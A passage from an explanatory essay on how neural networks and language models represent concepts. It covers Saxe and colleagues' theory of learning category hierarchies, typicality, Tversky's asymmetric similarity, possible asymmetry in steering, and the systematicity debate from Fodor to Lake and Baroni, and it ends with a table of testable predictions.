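where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the small starting strength. Apart from the logarithm, the time is proportional to 1/s. If bird–fish takes 100 rounds of training, animal–plant takes about 58. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks*, explain that the hidden layer makes this possible by letting similar items share what the network has learned. A network without one learns each pairing of item and property separately, and learns all the distinctions at about the same time.

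The order of learning produces temporary errors. For "salmon flies", the part shared by all four items contributes 0.25, the animal–plant distinction contributes 0.25, and the bird–fish distinction contributes −0.5, for a correct total of 0. Before the network learns the bird–fish distinction, the total is 0.5. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors with children's belief that worms have bones.

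Generalisation also becomes narrower during training. An item's coordinates in the hidden layer are its positions in the table above, each multiplied by the square root of the strength learned so far. All four patterns are equally long, so the cosine gives the extent to which a new fact about canaries carries over to another item:

| Distinctions learned | From canary to salmon | From canary to oak |
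|---|---|---|
| Shared part only | 1 | 1 |
| Shared part and animal–plant | 1 | 0.21 |
| All | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Young children, too, extend new facts to more distantly related things than older children do.

After training, the cosine between canary and salmon is 0.37 in the hidden layer, but the cosine between their lists of properties is 0.67. The hidden layer weights each distinction by its strength, while the output weights it by the square of its strength, so broad distinctions count for more in the network's answers. Activations and answers can therefore give different similarities even when a network has learned its task perfectly. This could be one reason the two sets of similarities matched only partly in Du and colleagues' study of language models.

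The relation between hidden layer and output is exact only if the network has the smallest weights that solve the task. Training from small random weights comes close to meeting this condition. Networks that start from large random weights can produce the same outputs with different hidden similarities, so a cosine may partly reflect the initial weights.

The theory also predicts that a network will miss some categories altogether. Suppose K items in a category tend to share L properties, among N items and M properties in total. The category's coherence is

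C = SNR × KL / √(NM)

where SNR measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside. If C is 1 or less, the network learns nothing about the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26. With 30 items, the coherence is only 0.95. An association that later comes in degrees may therefore depend on whether its category passed a sharp threshold.

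### Typicality as a coordinate

Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its position on a distinction, calculated as a weighted sum of the item's properties. On the animal–plant distinction, "moves" adds 1/3 and "flies" and "swims" add 1/6 each, while "has roots" subtracts 1/3 and "has bark" and "has petals" subtract 1/6 each. "Grows" has a weight of zero. A canary scores 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and a rose scores −1/3 − 1/6 = −1/2. A Venus flytrap, which has roots and petals but moves its leaves, would score 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/6 = −1/6, making it a third as typical a plant as the rose. Including the flytrap in the training data would change the weights somewhat.

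On Saxe and colleagues' definition, the most typical items are the most extreme rather than the most central. Prototype theory predicts that "penguin" becomes more typical as its activation approaches that of the average bird, and less typical if it moves past the average. Saxe and colleagues' definition predicts that, on a bird–fish distinction, "penguin" keeps becoming more typical as it moves further from fish. The low correlations that Shani and colleagues found don't count against this definition, because they came from cosines between items and category names.

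The evidence from language models supports overlap and broad-to-fine structure better than the theory's exact formulas. Sobotka and colleagues' results fit the claim about overlap, and Nava and Wyart's fit the claim about broad distinctions, but neither set depends on the formulas for learning time or typicality. The theory also assumes unrelated inputs and a linear network. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain the effects of context or how people assign items to roles in an event.

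### Is North Korea more like China than China is like North Korea?

The cosine between two features is the same in both directions, but human judgements of similarity can depend on the direction of comparison. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) reports that 66 of 69 students preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two groups of 77 students also rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order within each pair reversed between the groups. On average, they judged the less prominent country more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round.

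The asymmetry also appeared in a study by Tversky and Yoav Cohen that didn't use ratings. People saw two letters very briefly and judged whether they were the same. They called a simple letter the same as a standard that contained it, such as F compared with E, 17.1% of the time. When the simpler letter was the standard, they called the two the same 12.4% of the time.

Tversky's contrast model treats each object as a set of features:

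S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here f measures the prominence of a set of features. A ∩ B contains the features that both objects have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. People focus on the subject of the comparison, so α is larger than β. A prominent subject has many features of its own, which lower the similarity.

A related version divides the shared features by all the subject's features, f(A ∩ B)/f(A). Suppose we think of ten features of China and four of North Korea, all equally prominent, and the two countries share three of these features. North Korea's similarity to China is then 3/4, and China's similarity to North Korea is 3/10. If we write each country's features as a list of ones and zeros, the cosine is 3/√40 = 0.47 in both directions.

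The ratio has the same form as the rule for learning about onions, (c·g)/‖c‖². With lists of ones and zeros, the dot product counts shared features and the squared length counts the first item's features. A distributed representation can therefore generalise asymmetrically, provided its patterns differ in length, but the asymmetry doesn't always match the human one. People generalise more readily from typical birds, such as robins. If the pattern for "penguin" were half as long as the one for "robin" and pointed the same way, the rule would give 2 from penguins to robins and 0.5 from robins to penguins.

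Co-activation can also be directional. In the example with 10,000 passages, the "recipe" feature was active in 80% of the passages about oven temperature, but the "oven temperature" feature was active in only 40% of those about recipes. Phi and the cosine don't show this difference because they have the same value in both directions.

### How steering could be asymmetric

Steering effects need not be symmetric, because the direction researchers push along may differ from the direction later layers read. Suppose researchers push along a for China and b for North Korea, while later layers read China along r and North Korea along q. A unit push towards North Korea then changes the reading for China by b·r, which can be quite different from a·q, the change in the reading for North Korea after a unit push towards China.

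Pushing towards one feature can affect a second feature more than the reverse, even though the cosine between their directions is the same both ways. Suppose the direction for China is a = (1, 0) and the direction for North Korea is b = (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. Suppose also that the reading for China is the dot product with r = (1, 0), and the reading for North Korea is the dot product with q = (0, 1). Adding b then raises the reading for China by 0.6, but adding a leaves the reading for North Korea unchanged. Nonlinear steps can add further asymmetry, for example if a feature that is already strong responds less to a push.

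A test could use Tversky's pairs of countries and divide each indirect effect by the effect of steering the affected country directly, as with "beautiful" and "soft" earlier. If the associations match human judgements, steering the less prominent country should usually have the larger relative effect on the other. Asymmetries that didn't follow prominence could come from errors in the feature directions.

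Next-word predictions would be a weaker test, because word frequency could also make a language model's predictions asymmetric. Tversky notes that people say "tiger" in response to "leopard" more often than the reverse, which others had explained by "tiger" being the more common word. Frequency is a less likely explanation for Cho and colleagues' one-way effect of morality on grammar ratings. However, that effect doesn't show which directions in the model were responsible, because it came from changing the text.

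Tversky also questioned whether similarity behaves like distance. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar. If both similar pairs had cosines of 0.8, Jamaica and Russia would need a cosine of at least 0.28. With cosines of 0.5, the minimum would be −0.5, so this limit hardly affects the weak associations between most semantic axes. A language model's activations for "Cuba" can also differ between a passage about beaches and one about the Cold War, which avoids the problem.

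### Pet fish and other combinations

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that associations can't explain the systematic way people combine concepts. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". If a thought were only a set of active concepts, the two sentences would produce the same thought. Adding feature directions has the same problem, because a sum does not depend on the order of its parts.

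Fodor and Ernest Lepore made a related argument against prototypes. A goldfish is a very typical pet fish, but it is not a typical pet or a typical fish. Suppose we score things on three properties: furry, lives in a bowl and lives in the sea. If "pet" is (0.8, 0.1, 0) and "fish" is (0, 0.1, 0.8), their sum is (0.8, 0.2, 0.8). If we measure how typical a pet fish is by its cosine with this sum, a goldfish at (0, 1, 0) scores only 0.17, while a dog at (1, 0, 0) scores 0.70. Fodor and Lepore concluded that concepts can't be prototypes, because concepts combine and prototypes don't.

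One reply is that people learn about goldfish bowls from experience, so a theory of concepts shouldn't have to derive that knowledge from "pet" and "fish". A symbolic rule such as "is a pet and is a fish" picks out the right animals but doesn't identify the typical ones either. Fodor and Lepore can accept this, since they deny that typicality is part of a concept's meaning. So the disagreement is partly about what a theory of concepts should explain.

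Paul Smolensky answered the argument about John and Mary with a way to bind concepts to roles. His method multiplies every number in the pattern for John by every number in the pattern for "lover", does the same for Mary and "loved", and adds the results. If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), John's pattern occupies the first half of the combined list and Mary's the second. Swapping the roles swaps the halves, so the two sentences have different representations. Fodor replied that a network could equally well lack such bindings, so their possibility doesn't explain why human thought is systematic.

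Experiments suggest that a network's ability to combine concepts systematically depends heavily on its training. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that recurrent networks could learn "jump" and "walk twice" but usually failed on "jump twice". In 2023 they trained a transformer on many small tasks that required new combinations, and it combined instructions about as systematically as people did. Networks can therefore learn this ability, although their design does not guarantee it. Current language models easily distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

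Activations also provide some evidence that adding vectors is not always enough to combine concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude sentences about two people with different emotions. To respond as it did, Claude must have kept track of which person had which emotion, and a plain sum of the two emotion vectors could not represent that. Addition works in other cases, such as Park and colleagues' change from "king" to "queen".

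A comparison of four phrases could test whether addition is enough for "pet fish". If "pet" and "wild" contribute the same thing whatever noun follows, then at the noun

h(pet fish) − h(wild fish) − h(pet dog) + h(wild dog) = 0

If the result points towards "bowl", the model has added something specific to the combination, which the cosine between "pet" and "fish" could not have predicted.

### Predictions and tests

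| Prediction | Spreading activation | Conceptual spaces | Distributed representation | Fodor's symbolic account | Tested in networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associations are symmetric | Not necessarily; links can differ by direction | Yes, if the weights of the dimensions stay fixed | Cosines are; generalisation need not be | No prediction | Partly: Cho and colleagues found a one-way effect of morality on grammar ratings |
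| Activation spreads over several steps | Yes | No | Not necessarily; training can store indirect links as overlap | Only through inference | Partly: Feucht and colleagues found intermediate steps in arithmetic |
| Categories form convex regions | No prediction | Yes | Not necessarily | No prediction | Yes: Tětková and colleagues found approximate convexity |
| Associations depend on context | Yes, through other active concepts | Yes, through the weights of dimensions | Yes in nonlinear networks, but not in Saxe and colleagues' linear one | Basic meanings stay fixed | Yes: Karkada and colleagues found that context moves "May" towards its place among the months |
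| Concepts combine systematically | Not explained | By combining regions, though "pet fish" needs more | Possible with binding, but not guaranteed | Yes, necessarily | Yes: Lake and Baroni found that it depends on training |
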